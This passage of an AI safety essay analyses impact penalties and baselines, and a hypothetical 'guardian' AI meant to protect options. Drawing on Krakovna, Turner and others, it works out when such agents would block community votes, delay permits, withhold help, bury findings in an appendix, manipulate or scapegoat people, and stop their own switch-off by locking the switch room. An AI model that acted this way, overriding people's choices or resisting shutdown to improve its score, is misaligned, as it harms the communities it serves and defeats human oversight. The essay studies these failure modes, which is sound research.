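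The threshold is so high because wrongly standing aside loses far more value than wrongly blocking. If the agent blocks and the next task requires the library, it gets there one step late and loses 1% of the value. If it stands aside and the next task requires the money, it loses all of the value. A more patient agent loses even less from delay, so its threshold is higher. The later state has to be 10 times as likely at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 times as likely at γ = 0.999.

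The condition does not depend on the weight β. Lowering β makes it easier for a task to outweigh the incentive, but an agent with nothing else to do will interfere at any positive weight.

Learned probabilities do not help much either. With the weights from the four-state model (0.3 for Kept, 0.4 for Library, 0.3 for Dam and 0 for Burned), the same calculation compares 0.3 + 0.99 · 0.3, about 0.6, with 0.01 · 0.4, or 0.004. The agent still blocks the library, even though it is the most likely request. A vote for the library could count as evidence about what people will ask for next, but the agent would keep blocking it until the vote raised the library's probability to about 99%.

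### Sushi and a pallet

Researchers have tested the prediction in gridworlds like the one with the box. For the paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld that represents a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. After each of the agent's actions, the belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there by stepping into the dish's square, which knocks the dish off the belt, or by a route of the same length that leaves the dish alone.

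The agents learned over 10,000 attempts, and the experimenters averaged the results over 20 repetitions with different random numbers. The scale is the same as for the box, except that 0 now means the agent removed the sushi. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, leaving the dish alone most of the time. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 when they measured from the starting state, whichever form of discounting and difference the experimenters chose. Agents using the same measures with either of the two inaction baselines performed almost perfectly.

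The zero is informative because the experimenters tried eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, and reported the best result for each penalty, so none of these weights improved on zero for the starting-state baseline. However, the two routes were equally long, so taking the sushi did not slow the agent down, and even a slight incentive could determine whether it took the sushi.

Unreachability with a starting-state baseline did not lead to interference, but only because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did. The penalty was therefore at its maximum of 1 on every route and gave no reason to prefer one over another. In the reserve case, however, the agent can keep the starting state within reach by freezing the account, and unreachability gives it the largest incentive of the three measures to do so.

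In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues changed the restaurant so that interfering required a longer route than going directly to the goal. They counted how many times per attempt the agent interfered by taking the sushi, over the last 1,000 attempts. Agents with the exact future-task reward averaged 1 interference per attempt without the baseline policy and 0 with it, over 10 seeds. Agents that used a neural network's approximation of that reward averaged 0.64 without the baseline and 0.05 with it, over 50 seeds. An agent with no safety term never interfered. Neither did one rewarded for reversibility, again because the starting state was lost in any case.

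These agents made a detour to take food from somebody, which is stronger evidence of an incentive to interfere than a choice between equal routes. However, the experiments gave future tasks a heavy weight, which favoured interference, and with a smaller weight the detour might not have been worth the time. For the approximate agents, the baseline removed most of the interference without changing the number of side effects they caused in the other test worlds.

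Turner and colleagues obtained the same result in a different scene, called Interference. A pallet moves left towards a person, and the agent stops the pallet by touching it. Reaching the goal earns 1, and the experimenters subtract 2, in a score that the agent never sees, if the pallet does not get through. They compared seven agents: an ordinary one, one with relative reachability, and five versions of attainable utility. Only the version that measured from the starting state went out of its way to stop the pallet. That version differed from the full method only in its baseline, and it passed the test in which the agent must not push a crate into a corner, so the baseline caused the interference, rather than a general failure to learn.

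The people in these worlds are only scripted processes. In the diner's case, the dish disappears when it reaches the last square. He has no reasons for eating and no right to the dish, and when the agent takes it he does not object, take it back or switch the agent off. The experimenters also decided in advance that interference was wrong and built that judgement into the score. The results therefore support only the claim that these agents respond to a person's action as they would to any other event that closes off states. They don't show how such an agent would deal with people who argue or resist. Resistance could make blocking less worthwhile, but an agent with 75 at stake could also have a reason to prevent the resistance.

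### When the starting state is evidence of what people want

The starting-state baseline has a rationale. Turner and colleagues note that it relies on the assumption that the world was already well arranged when the agent arrived, as in the example of the vase on the table.

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) used that assumption to build a method that does more than penalise change. In their example, Alice has lived in a room for some time before a robot arrives, and a fragile vase in the middle of the room is still intact. Most ways of walking about would have broken the vase, so Alice probably took care to avoid it. The method works out how Alice would have acted under many possible reward functions and selects the one that makes the present state most likely. The robot then acts on a weighted sum of this inferred reward and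 the reward for its own task.

One test world contains a toy train that runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot with a simple penalty on deviations from the starting state broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences left the train running. The train's position changed constantly and didn't help explain the state of the room, so the method gave it no weight.

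Another world bears more directly on irreversible choices. The train now stops after ten steps without a new battery, and nobody can replenish the supply. Alice began with two batteries, and one is left when the robot arrives. The robot's stated task is only to stand at a door, although Alice also wants the train to keep running. Robots using a deviation penalty or relative reachability let the train stop because using the last battery counted as a side effect. The preference-inferring robot took the missing battery as a sign that Alice wanted a running train more than a spare battery, so it used the last one. Shah and colleagues contrast their method with penalties on lost reachability or attainable utility, which they say penalise all irreversible effects, including those that people want.

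Their method works here because Alice had already used a battery. The community's reserve is intact, which looks like the choice of people who want to keep it. The problem gets worse with time. When Shah and colleagues let the method assume that Alice had been active for longer, the unbroken vase became stronger evidence that she cared about it. In a world with apple trees, two apples picked in 100 steps suggested that she had little interest in apples. By the same reasoning, a community that takes ten years to decide how to use a bequest, as people sensibly might before an irreversible decision, would appear not to want a library.

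The method can also make the opposite error. In one test, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She had never had an occasion to break it, so the method learned nothing from finding it intact, and the robot broke it. The method would have just as little history to learn from if someone had received a bequest only last week.

Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to interfere in changing environments because it also relies on the starting state. In the toy train test, the environment was changing and the robot did not try to stop it, which counts against that expectation as a general rule. But Alice acts only before the robot arrives, so the tests don't show what the robot would do if she then decided on something new. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that the inferred reward will usually favour the status quo and conflict with a task that requires change. They suggested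 that the robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* treats the starting state as informative because people made it what it is, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) models that state as a choice people made from all the possible starting states. The vote for the library is also a choice by the same community, and it is more recent and much easier to interpret than an untouched bank balance. If the starting state is evidence of what people want, the vote is stronger evidence. A fixed baseline cannot account for the vote, because it keeps comparing the world with what people wanted before they changed their minds.

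Most designers have given up the starting-state baseline. By 2021, according to Lindner and colleagues, recent work mainly compared the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, either from the beginning or at its last step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) rejects the starting-state baseline because it may penalise changes that the agent did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes inaction as a common reference point in research on side effects. When inaction is the reference point, the baseline includes a library that the community would have built anyway.

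## What comparing with inaction repairs and what it leaves open

An inaction baseline is the agent's estimate of what the world would be like now if the agent had done nothing since the start. If a community would have built a library anyway, the library exists in both the baseline and the real world, and the money and the chance of a dam are gone from both. In the formula for relative reachability, R(s′; x) and R(s; x) fall together for each lost state x, so the loss adds nothing to the penalty. For the same reason, agents with this baseline did not interfere with the diner's sushi.

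The stepwise inaction baseline keeps the agent's real history up to its last action and replaces only that action with doing nothing. An agent that stands aside while the builders work is already doing nothing, so it again incurs no penalty. Once the agent has changed something, the inaction baseline penalizes it at every step for as long as the difference lasts, while the stepwise baseline penalizes it only once, when it acts.

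Both baselines require predicting what would happen without the agent. In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model for making this prediction. A guardian would have to work out for itself how people would have voted.

### Why doing nothing scores best

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proved that a baseline policy removes the interference incentive in any deterministic world, meaning one in which chance plays no part. Their Proposition 2 says that for every policy π,

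W<sub>π</sub>(s<sub>0</sub>) ≤ W<sub>π′</sub>(s<sub>0</sub>)

where π′ is the default and W is the value of a policy when the agent receives only the auxiliary reward.

The proof uses the imaginary reference agent, which starts each future task from the world that the default would have produced. Suppose the real agent has followed some policy and now needs n steps to complete a future task that takes the reference agent n′ steps. The task's value is the smaller of γ<sup>n</sup> and γ<sup>n′</sup>, so it is at most γ<sup>n′</sup>. An agent that had followed the default would be in the same state as the reference agent, so it would also need n′ steps and would get exactly γ<sup>n′</sup>. Therefore, no policy can beat the default on any task at any step, or on the weighted total.

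The argument is shorter for a penalty such as relative reachability. The penalty is never negative, and an agent that does nothing is always in its own baseline state, where the penalty is zero. This reasoning depends on the baseline rather than on what the penalty measures, so it works for almost any measure of difference, including one unrelated to options.

The baseline changes when the agent stands aside in the two-state example. Without a baseline, the agent stood aside only if people were at least 100 times as likely to want the later state as the earlier one. With the baseline, the task of returning to the earlier state is worth 0 whatever the agent does, because the reference agent can't get back there. The task of reaching the later state is worth 1 if the agent stands aside and 0.99 if it blocks, so the agent stands aside if there is any chance that people will want the later state.

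The theorem is weaker than it may sound because its inequality allows ties. An agent with no interference incentive can still be indifferent between letting people build their library and stopping them.

### The price of blocking

The following figures are hand calculations from the published formulas, because nobody has run the reserve as an experiment. The community has voted for the library and will build it at the next step unless someone interferes. The baseline is then Library, from which only Library is reachable. If the agent does nothing, the actual state matches the baseline. If it freezes the account, the actual state is Kept, from which it can still reach all four states.

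| Version of relative reachability | Penalty per step for standing aside | Penalty per step for freezing the account |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated, no discounting | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated, discount factor 0.99 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Absolute, no discounting | 0 | 3/4 |

The truncated penalty counts only losses, and an agent with a frozen account has lost nothing, since it could still have the library built. Discounting adds a small loss because the library is one step away instead of already there. Its reachability falls from 1 to 0.99, and averaging that loss of 0.01 over four states gives a penalty of 0.0025. The absolute penalty also counts the three states that freezing keeps reachable and that building the library would have closed off.

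With the inaction baseline and a discount factor of 0.99, the truncated, discounted penalty for freezing the account adds up to 0.25 over time, and the absolute penalty adds up to 75. With the starting-state baseline, standing aside incurred a penalty of 75 and freezing incurred none. Switching to the inaction baseline therefore exactly reverses the incentive under the absolute penalty, while the truncated penalties only slightly discourage freezing.

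This matters when the agent has some other reason to block. Suppose its task reward includes 1 for closing the year with a healthy balance, which the builders' invoice would spoil. With a penalty weight of 1, an agent with the truncated, discounted penalty freezes the account, because it loses 0.25 and gains 1. A designer could deter it by raising the weight above 4. Without discounting, the truncated penalty is zero, so no weight is high enough. The stepwise baseline penalizes a freeze that stays in force by itself only once, so the total is 0.0025 for the truncated, discounted penalty and 0.75 for the absolute one. At a weight of 1, neither would outweigh the reward.

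The absolute penalty is just as large for rescuing the reserve from a fire, and an agent may be able to reduce it. In the 2020 post *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, Stuart Armstrong imagined a robot that earns a reward for stepping on a blue button and receives an attainable-utility penalty based on a red one. The robot has no interest in the red button, but its route to the blue button passes near it. This changes how soon the robot could press the red button, so it is penalized. The robot therefore gains by disabling its own ability to turn towards the red button, giving up moves it would never have made just to reduce the penalty. Armstrong found the same problem with the starting-state baseline and both inaction baselines.

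Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traced the fault to the penalty's search over everything the agent could do, not to resetting the baseline at each step, so a different baseline would not fix it. In the reserve example, an agent that freezes the account could also give up its own power to build the dam or burn the money. It could then reach only Kept and Library, and its absolute penalty would fall from 3/4 to 1/4 per step, even though the community would be no less blocked than before.

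### A vote that could go either way

Proposition 2 does not cover worlds with chance events. To see why, take the person who knocks over a vase one time in ten, and suppose the agent compares the real room with a separately simulated one. If the two outcomes are independent, the person breaks the vase in reality but not in the simulation 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time, and the agent is then penalized for a breakage it had no part in. It can avoid the penalty by keeping the person out of the room.

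A vote works in the same way. Let p be the probability that the community chooses the library, and suppose that it otherwise keeps the money. An agent that stands aside pays 3/4 whenever the real community builds and the simulated one does not, so its expected penalty per step is

p · (1 − p) · 3/4

An agent that calls off the vote stays in Kept and, with the truncated, undiscounted penalty, incurs no penalty. If the result is certain, p is 1 and the expected penalty for holding the vote is zero, as the theorem requires. At p = 0.9 it is about 0.07. It peaks at p = 0.5, where it is about 0.19 per step, or roughly 19 in total, so the agent has the strongest reason to call off a vote when the community is evenly divided.

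Testing each chance outcome separately, as Krakovna and colleagues suggested, would remove the penalty. But outside a simulation, the agent would have to know how a particular vote would have gone if the agent had done nothing.

Lindner and colleagues suggested another approach, based on an argument by Armstrong and Levinstein, which compares probabilities instead of particular histories. If the library has a 50% chance when the agent does nothing, then doing nothing incurs no penalty. Calling off the vote lowers the chance to zero and counts as an impact. This removes the incentive to interfere, except that an agent could call off the vote and toss a coin instead. The chance would still be 50%, so the agent would incur no penalty for taking the decision away from the community unless the model recorded who had made it.

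In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that used the idea. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) trains a predictive model on a related difference. For each action, it takes the expected number of times each possible transition would follow, with later transitions discounted, and subtracts the same quantity for a reference, so that whatever would happen in either case cancels out.

### Undoing one's own work

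The inaction baseline also creates a bad incentive known as offsetting, in which an agent cancels the effects of its own work. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this with a second conveyor belt, which carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for taking the vase off. In the baseline world the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Many of the agents took the vase off, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt, where it broke.

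With the inaction baseline, every absolute penalty led to offsetting, and so did discounted truncated relative reachability. Undiscounted truncated relative reachability did not. The agent can always put the vase back, so taking it off the belt is reversible and incurs no penalty to offset. With the stepwise baseline, no agent put the vase back, because the penalty for a change applies only once, in the same step that earns the reward.

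These results are awkward for a designer who wants to protect people's choices. Only the absolute difference substantially penalizes blocking the library, but with the inaction baseline it leads to offsetting. The undiscounted, truncated penalty avoids offsetting with that baseline, but it doesn't penalize blocking at all. The designer needs the stepwise baseline to penalize blocking without creating an incentive to offset.

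Offsetting becomes more dangerous the longer a system runs. Suppose the agent set up a bus service ten years ago because the community asked for one. The buses don't exist in the inaction baseline, so the agent may still have a reason to withdraw them, even though people have since taken jobs along the route. Naiff and Goel (2023) warn in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, that reversing an old change can do severe harm because people may have made decisions that depend on it.

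Under the stepwise baseline, the bus service counts as part of the world once it exists, but this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the baseline includes the broken vase and the agent never receives a penalty for it.

The usual correction is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing from now on. The agent runs one rollout from the real state and another from the baseline state, then compares them. In the 2018 paper, the value of a state for a given source x becomes

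RV<sub>x</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>) = (1 − γ) · Σ<sub>k</sub> γ<sup>k</sup> · V<sub>x</sub>(s<sub>t+k</sub>)

where s<sub>t+k</sub> is the state after k further steps of inaction. The vase breaks in one rollout and not in the other, so the agent pays at the moment it lets go.

Rollouts penalize the agent for a delayed effect but give it no reason to prevent that effect afterwards. In an example from the 2020 paper, the agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout penalizes the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door. From then on, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door would not reduce the penalty, and the agent leaves it open. The inaction baseline compares the house with one where nobody opened the door, so the agent has a reason to close it.

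The same problem arises with a car. The agent accelerates towards its destination, and if it then does nothing, the car will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The stepwise penalty for the collision applies when the agent accelerates. After that, the collision is the default, and the agent would probably receive a further penalty for braking.

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting, but only closing the door is welcome, because opening it was just a means of getting to the shop, whereas saving the vase was the purpose of the task. Krakovna and colleagues recommended the inaction baseline in 2020 because it handles delayed effects reliably. A designer can then discourage unwelcome offsetting through the task reward, for instance by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase remains intact instead of once when it leaves the belt.

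Lindner and colleagues objected that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also lead the agent to ignore bad side effects of the finished task. They added that many tasks have no distinct finish, and that an agent with a continuing reward has a reason to avoid being switched off. They considered offsetting unsolved and called for a new baseline, but designers still choose between the existing ones. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* adopted the stepwise baseline in 2025 because it does not penalize an agent for doing nothing or penalize it repeatedly for the same effect.

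### People who react to the agent

So far, people in the reserve example have done only what they would have done without the agent. But a useful system changes what people decide. Suppose that without the agent the community would have built the dam. The agent's task is to survey the valley, and it finds that the dam would flood the lower farms. The community reads the survey and votes for the library instead.

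With the inaction baseline, the comparison state is now Dam. If the agent lets the library go ahead, it has lost the dam relative to that state. Under truncated, undiscounted relative reachability, the penalty is 1/4 per step, or 25 in total. If the agent freezes the account, the dam is still reachable and there is no penalty. The agent therefore again has an incentive to block people, a third as large as the original. Proposition 2 does not rule this out, because it compares policies from the starting state with the task removed, and this agent has already left the default course to do its task.

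The absolute difference gives a stranger result. The penalty is now 1/2 per step for the library, 3/4 for freezing the account, and zero for the dam, so the agent minimizes its penalty by getting the dam built, against the vote and its own survey.

AI safety researchers call such motives stasis incentives. In one thought experiment, a system completes its task and then alters its programmers' minds so that they do whatever they would have done if it had never acted. In another, a system that cannot avoid disturbing the weather builds a machine to control it, so that its later actions will cause no further disturbance. Each system has a limited task and a penalty on its own impact, and it controls its surroundings because other people and natural processes would otherwise spread the effects of its actions.

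The stepwise baseline removes part of the problem. Once the agent has published the survey, the vote for the library becomes the default outcome, and the agent gains nothing by stopping it. But the rollout includes the vote, so the agent is penalized 1/4 when it publishes. The penalty would be smaller for a survey that changed nobody's mind, so the agent could reduce it by burying the information about the flooded farms in an appendix.

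Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Some consider the penalty desirable, because a careful adviser also thinks about what people will do with the advice, and an agent that ignored their reactions could cause harm through them. Others worry that the agent can lower the penalty by limiting people's reactions in advance, for example by delivering the survey only after the contract for the dam has become binding. A reasonable person would use foresight about these reactions well, but the penalty measures only how far people's choices depart from the default, not whether their decisions are better informed.

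More capable agents would foresee more of these reactions. Lindner and colleagues argue that where small actions have large consequences, an agent that can predict those consequences in detail will incur a large penalty for almost anything it does. With a high penalty weight it does nothing, and a weight low enough to let it act may not prevent real damage. Their examples involve physical systems such as the weather, but a society that reads the agent's surveys is at least as sensitive to small actions.

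### What inaction means for a guardian

All these calculations assume that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. In a gridworld, it is one of the available actions. The episode with the vase and the belt lasts 20 steps, and then the environment resets. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues took the default as given and left the question of how to choose it to later work.

Armstrong and Levinstein defined inaction as the system never having been switched on. Most later work instead imagines a system that is present but passive. Lindner and colleagues note that the two can differ because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. For a guardian, the difference could be large. Suppose the community never proposes the dam because everyone expects the guardian to object. A passive guardian would discourage them just as much, so the dam is missing from the baseline too and the guardian receives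 no penalty. If the baseline is a world that never had a guardian, the community has built the dam there, while in reality it still has the money. The absolute penalty is then 3/4, but the truncated penalty is still zero because the guardian itself could build the dam.

Comparing with a world that never had a guardian also becomes harder over time. After fifty years, that world would have different laws, different towns and many different people, so no one could say with confidence whether its community would have built a library.

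The stepwise baseline avoids this long comparison but has trouble when people rely on the system to act. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a motorway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. The inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. Krakovna and colleagues had pointed out in 2018 that if a driving agent on a winding road is compared with one that does nothing and crashes, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too.

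Suppose the guardian has taken over fire protection and the community has dismissed its watchmen. If the guardian skipped a single action, the reserve would burn, so the stepwise baseline is Burned. Under the truncated, undiscounted penalty, the guardian can then burn the money itself or freeze the account without any penalty. If it keeps the fire away and lets the community build the library, it receives a penalty of 1/4 for losing the option of reaching Burned. Learned weights could remove that absurd penalty by giving Burned no value, but they would not penalize freezing the account. The more people depend on the guardian, the worse the outcome of its inaction, and the more harm it can do without a penalty.

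A designer could replace inaction with a default course that is safe in itself, such as following the road. Lindner and colleagues point out that this takes expert knowledge of each situation and is not always feasible. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), a working paper on insuring AI agents' actions, proposes fixing the defaults in a contract. For every action with outside consequences, the contract names the least committing action that serves the same intent. The default for sending an e-mail is saving a draft, and the default for paying an invoice is preparing the payment for approval. The agent's operator pays a toll equal to the difference in risk between the action and its default, and cannot choose a more convenient default after seeing the toll.

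For a guardian that wants to freeze the account, the natural default would be to propose a freeze and let the community decide. This is a more sensible comparison than a world in which the reserve burns. But Chen's toll is zero for any action that carries less risk than its default. If the contract counts spending the reserve as a loss, an immediate freeze carries less risk than a proposal the community might reject, so it incurs no toll. For the freeze to incur one, the parties to the contract would also have to count blocking a vote as a loss.

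*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a related baseline that Kosoy proposed in 2021 for an agent that can hand any decision to a human. The baseline is the expected result if the agent always does so. Kosoy uses it to judge how well the agent performs, but a penalty could use the same comparison. A guardian that always deferred would let the community build its library, so building the library would count as the default and freezing the account as a departure from it. The reserve example requires this meaning of inaction. However, the baseline assumes that people can still do the guardian's work, and a community that dismissed its watchmen decades ago may have nobody left who knows how to fight a fire.

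## Why a mandate to protect options brings the incentive back

A community that has dismissed its watchmen needs someone to fight its fires, but none of the penalties described so far would make a guardian do it. A penalty limits the damage an agent does while it works on some other task, whereas a mandate instructs the agent to keep the world in a certain condition, whatever threatens to change it. Under the inaction baseline, an agent isn't penalized for anything that would have happened anyway, so the penalty gives it no reason to block the library. But a guardian is meant to change some of those outcomes, such as a pandemic or a war.

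### Excusing the library excuses the fire

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the default course of action should represent "what happens by default, rather than a safe course of action", and said their method aims to capture the heuristic of "do no harm". A doctor who stays at home all day does no harm in this sense, even if her patients die.

The reserve example shows how much the two jobs differ. Suppose a mandate rewards the guardian at each step with the average reachability of the four states. The guardian gets 1 while the money is in the account and 1/4 once it has been spent on a library or a dam, or has burned. The guardian therefore gains 3/4 per step by freezing the account the day before the builders arrive, and the same amount by putting out a lightning fire before it burns the money. The table compares this mandate with one that uses the learned weights from earlier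 (0.3 for Kept, 0.4 for Library, 0.3 for Dam and 0 for Burned) and with two penalties that use the inaction baseline. Reachability is not discounted.

| What the guardian is scored on | Gain per step from preventing the library | Gain per step from preventing the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate, equal weights | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Mandate, learned weights | 0.6 | 1 |
| Truncated penalty, inaction baseline | 0 | 0 |
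| Absolute penalty, inaction baseline | −3/4 | −3/4 |

Most people would want a positive number for the fire and zero or less for the library, and no row has that pattern. The learned weights at least rank the fire as the greater loss, but a guardian with nothing else to do would still prevent both. Switching from a mandate to a penalty doesn't help, because the library and the fire would both happen by default, so measuring against the baseline exempts both from the penalty or neither.

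The formal definition of interference also misses this problem. Its test removes the task reward and checks whether the agent still gains by leaving the default course. A guardian's task is to protect options, so removing the task reward removes its only reason to block people's decisions. A guardian that blocks every irreversible decision people make therefore passes the test.

### Clinginess and scapegoating

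A designer could try to make the guardian prevent only losses with natural causes and leave human decisions alone. The guardian would then have to work out who caused each loss. Alex Turner, who later co-wrote *Conservative Agency*, ran into a dilemma when he worked on this question for ordinary impact penalties in 2018. If the penalty counts everyone's effects, the agent becomes "clingy", his word for an agent that stops other people, as well as itself, from having certain effects. If the penalty counts only the agent's own effects, the agent can scapegoat, escaping the penalty by getting somebody else to cause the damage.

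One of Turner's examples is a small forest fire. An agent could light the fire, persuade someone else to light it, or unintentionally provoke someone into lighting it. It could also set off a long chain of events, or a tiny disturbance, that ends with someone striking a match. People usually feel less responsible the further down this list they go, and Turner suspected that this is because they are uncertain about the consequences. An agent that could predict everything would see that in every case there is a fire only if it acts. It would then have reason to take precautions against anything other people might do as a result of its actions.

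To look for a solution, Turner imagined a person and a machine that each choose an action at every turn. He assumed that the machine could predict everything perfectly and list every side effect separately. The obvious rule penalizes the machine for anything that would not have happened if it had done nothing. But people change their minds in response to what a machine does, and the rule penalizes the machine for that too. Suppose the person could not break a vase where it stood. If the machine pushes the vase to the left and she then decides to break it, the rule penalizes the machine for the breakage.

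Turner's replacement runs two simulations for each step of the machine's plan, one in which the machine stops after that step and one in which it stops just before it. The method penalizes only effects that appear in the first simulation but not the second, and that also occur in the real outcome. The last condition prevents a penalty when the machine pushes a vase off a table and then catches it, because stopping after the push would break the vase but completing the plan does not. The method treats the person's decisions as her own and excludes them from the comparison, so the machine has no reason to stop her from breaking things.

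Turner's rule solves clinginess but gives the agent an incentive to scapegoat. In the valley survey, the agent reports that a dam would flood the lower farms, and the community votes for the library instead. The rule doesn't penalize the agent for the vote, which is an improvement on the inaction baseline. But if the agent made up the flooding because a library suits its task better, it still avoids the penalty, because the community still made the decision. Turner pointed out that an agent could also threaten people or coerce them more directly. His rule is safe only if nobody can manipulate the people whose choices it exempts.

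He asked what test, free of value judgements, could distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it for her own reasons after the machine has acted. He had none, but guessed that a better method might use something like the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a joint result among the people who produced it according to what each adds. This doesn't seem to help in the reserve case. The switch from dam to library required both the survey and the vote, so the formula would assign half of it to the agent and half to the community, whether the survey was honest or invented.

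Commenters disagreed with Turner about which half of the dilemma mattered more. One thought an incentive to manipulate people was potentially very bad. This commenter doubted that penalising an agent for people's reactions would lead it to immobilise them, since immobilising people is itself a very large effect. The penalty might instead teach the agent to avoid undue influence. The commenter also suggested that the choice might really be between manipulation and offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own work, and wondered whether some combination of baselines could avoid both. Another commenter proposed that an agent could learn to rate manipulation as high-impact. Turner answered that nobody had a robust definition of manipulation, because the idea depends on values attached to free will. He also didn't know how to count stopping people from having effects as an effect itself without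 giving the agent a strong incentive to offset.

The point about immobilising people holds to some extent for an agent with a limited task, because the absolute penalty is as large for freezing the account as for burning the money. It doesn't hold for a guardian with a mandate to protect options, whose score is highest when nobody closes off any.

### An escape that needs a separate task

Later in 2018 Turner gave up trying to divide effects according to who caused them. He proposed measuring how an action changes the agent's own ability to achieve a range of goals, an idea that became attainable utility. He argued that this avoided both halves of the dilemma. The agent has no reason to stop people from acting, because its action is always compared with doing nothing from the present moment on. It also gains nothing by using a substitute, because the penalty doesn't depend on who is to blame.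 The penalty for building a powerful successor is about the same as the penalty for becoming that successor.

Turner thought an agent might still cheat the measure, for example through clinginess and concealment, by which he meant reducing the impact of people's reactions to its plans. An agent that buries the flooded farms in an appendix is doing this. Turner proposed an extra check called intent verification, which adds a prohibitive penalty to any action that fails to make the agent's main goal more achievable than doing nothing would. Burying a finding doesn't help get the valley surveyed, so it should incur the penalty.

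Intent verification separates what an agent does for its task from what it does to lower its penalty. It can't do this for a guardian whose task is to keep options open. Freezing the account and hiding a plan for a library that the community might like both help the guardian achieve its main goal, so both would pass the check. Turner's way of avoiding the incentive depends on the agent having a task that other people's decisions don't affect much, but those decisions strongly affect the guardian's task.

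### A war and a reform have the same authors

An exemption for human decisions would also remove much of the point of having a guardian. If a careless treasurer dropped a match on the money, a guardian that acts only against natural threats would not intervene, because a person caused the loss. A designer could have the guardian prevent accidents too, but deliberate attacks would still be exempt. Goertzel wanted his Nanny largely because he expected people to acquire the means of mass destruction, and people generally use weapons on purpose.

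A war can begin with a decision by a lawful government, have the support of most of the population and involve millions of people acting under orders. The abolition of a two-hundred-year-old council can also begin with a lawful government's decision. Both are deliberate, collective and irreversible. If the guardian counts losses that people cause deliberately, it has a reason to resist the reform, but if it ignores them, it has no reason to prevent the war. More precise information about who did what would not give it grounds for treating the two differently.

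The cases do differ in how many people die, whether the victims had any say, and what the survivors can do afterwards. Whether the people affected consented is a more promising test than authorship, though it has its own difficulties. The number of deaths matters for reasons that a count of reachable states does not capture. A designer who adds these considerations may well get a better guardian, but would then be writing the account of harm that a score for lost options was supposed to replace.

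The exemption also gives the guardian a reason to shift responsibility for lost options onto people. Suppose it needs the reserve to pay for a fire engine. It is penalized for the lost options if it spends the money itself, but not if it persuades the treasurer to sign the order, because the loss then counts as a human decision.

### When a guardian would resist

The formula of Krakovna and colleagues, with its weight β on the measured loss, is enough to work out when resistance pays. Let L be the total discounted loss if people go ahead with a decision, q the share of that loss the guardian expects to avert by resisting, and C what resistance costs it, including effort, forgone reward and any fine the designer has attached. The guardian resists when

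β · q · L > C

For the library, L is 75, as calculated earlier with equal weights and a discount factor of 0.99. If β is 1 and a freeze is certain to work, the guardian freezes the account whenever doing so costs less than 75.

An ordinary task limits how large the penalty weight β can be. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues could raise β only until it would have stopped the agent from doing its task. A guardian whose only job is to protect options has no other task for a large β to interfere with, so the same procedure would set no upper limit. A high β makes almost any form of resistance worthwhile for the guardian.

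Resistance can take forms other than a veto. The next table gives the largest sacrifice that would still be worth making for each of four kinds of resistance to the library, with β set to 1. The changes in probability are invented for illustration.

| Form of resistance | Effect on the library | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Veto: the guardian freezes the account | Never built | 75 |
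| Withheld help: it declines to draw up the plans | Chance of building falls by 20 percentage points | 15 |
| Persuasion: it argues for waiting | Chance of building falls by 10 percentage points | 7.5 |
| Delay: it holds up the permit for ten steps | Built ten steps late | 7.2 |

Suppose a designer sees the danger and imposes a penalty of 80 on the guardian for any veto. The guardian no longer gains by freezing the account, but the other three rows are unchanged. It can renew a ten-step delay each time it expires, as long as the penalty for each renewal is less than about 7, and endless renewal has the same effect as a veto. Declining to help may carry no penalty, since it consists of doing nothing, and it could be enough to stop construction in a community that relies on the guardian for engineering.

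Persuasion is the hardest to control. A penalty on all advice would keep the guardian from reporting a crack in the library's foundations, and a penalty on manipulation alone requires a definition of manipulation, which Turner couldn't supply. The guardian would also always have a reason to find cracks. Each true warning might be useful, but its choice of warnings would favour leaving things as they are.

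People might decide to switch the guardian off so that they could build in peace, and preventing that would also be worth up to 75. An experiment by Krakovna and colleagues is mildly reassuring. In a gridworld where agents could disable their own off switch, no agent with a starting-state baseline did so, which they thought was probably because disabling the switch was irreversible. However, switching off ended the episode, so these agents had no later penalties to avoid. A guardian whose mandate covers the world after its own shutdown would count the library that people then built. It could also prevent the switch-off reversibly, for example by locking the switch's room and keeping the key.

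### A threshold on size

A guardian that objected to every irreversible choice would be intolerable, so a designer might let it act only on losses above a certain size. With the learned weights, this works for a single community. The library scores 0.6, the dam 0.7 and the fire 1, so a guardian with a threshold of 0.8 allows the library and the dam but acts against the fire. This depends on the guardian having learned that nobody wants what the fire leaves behind.

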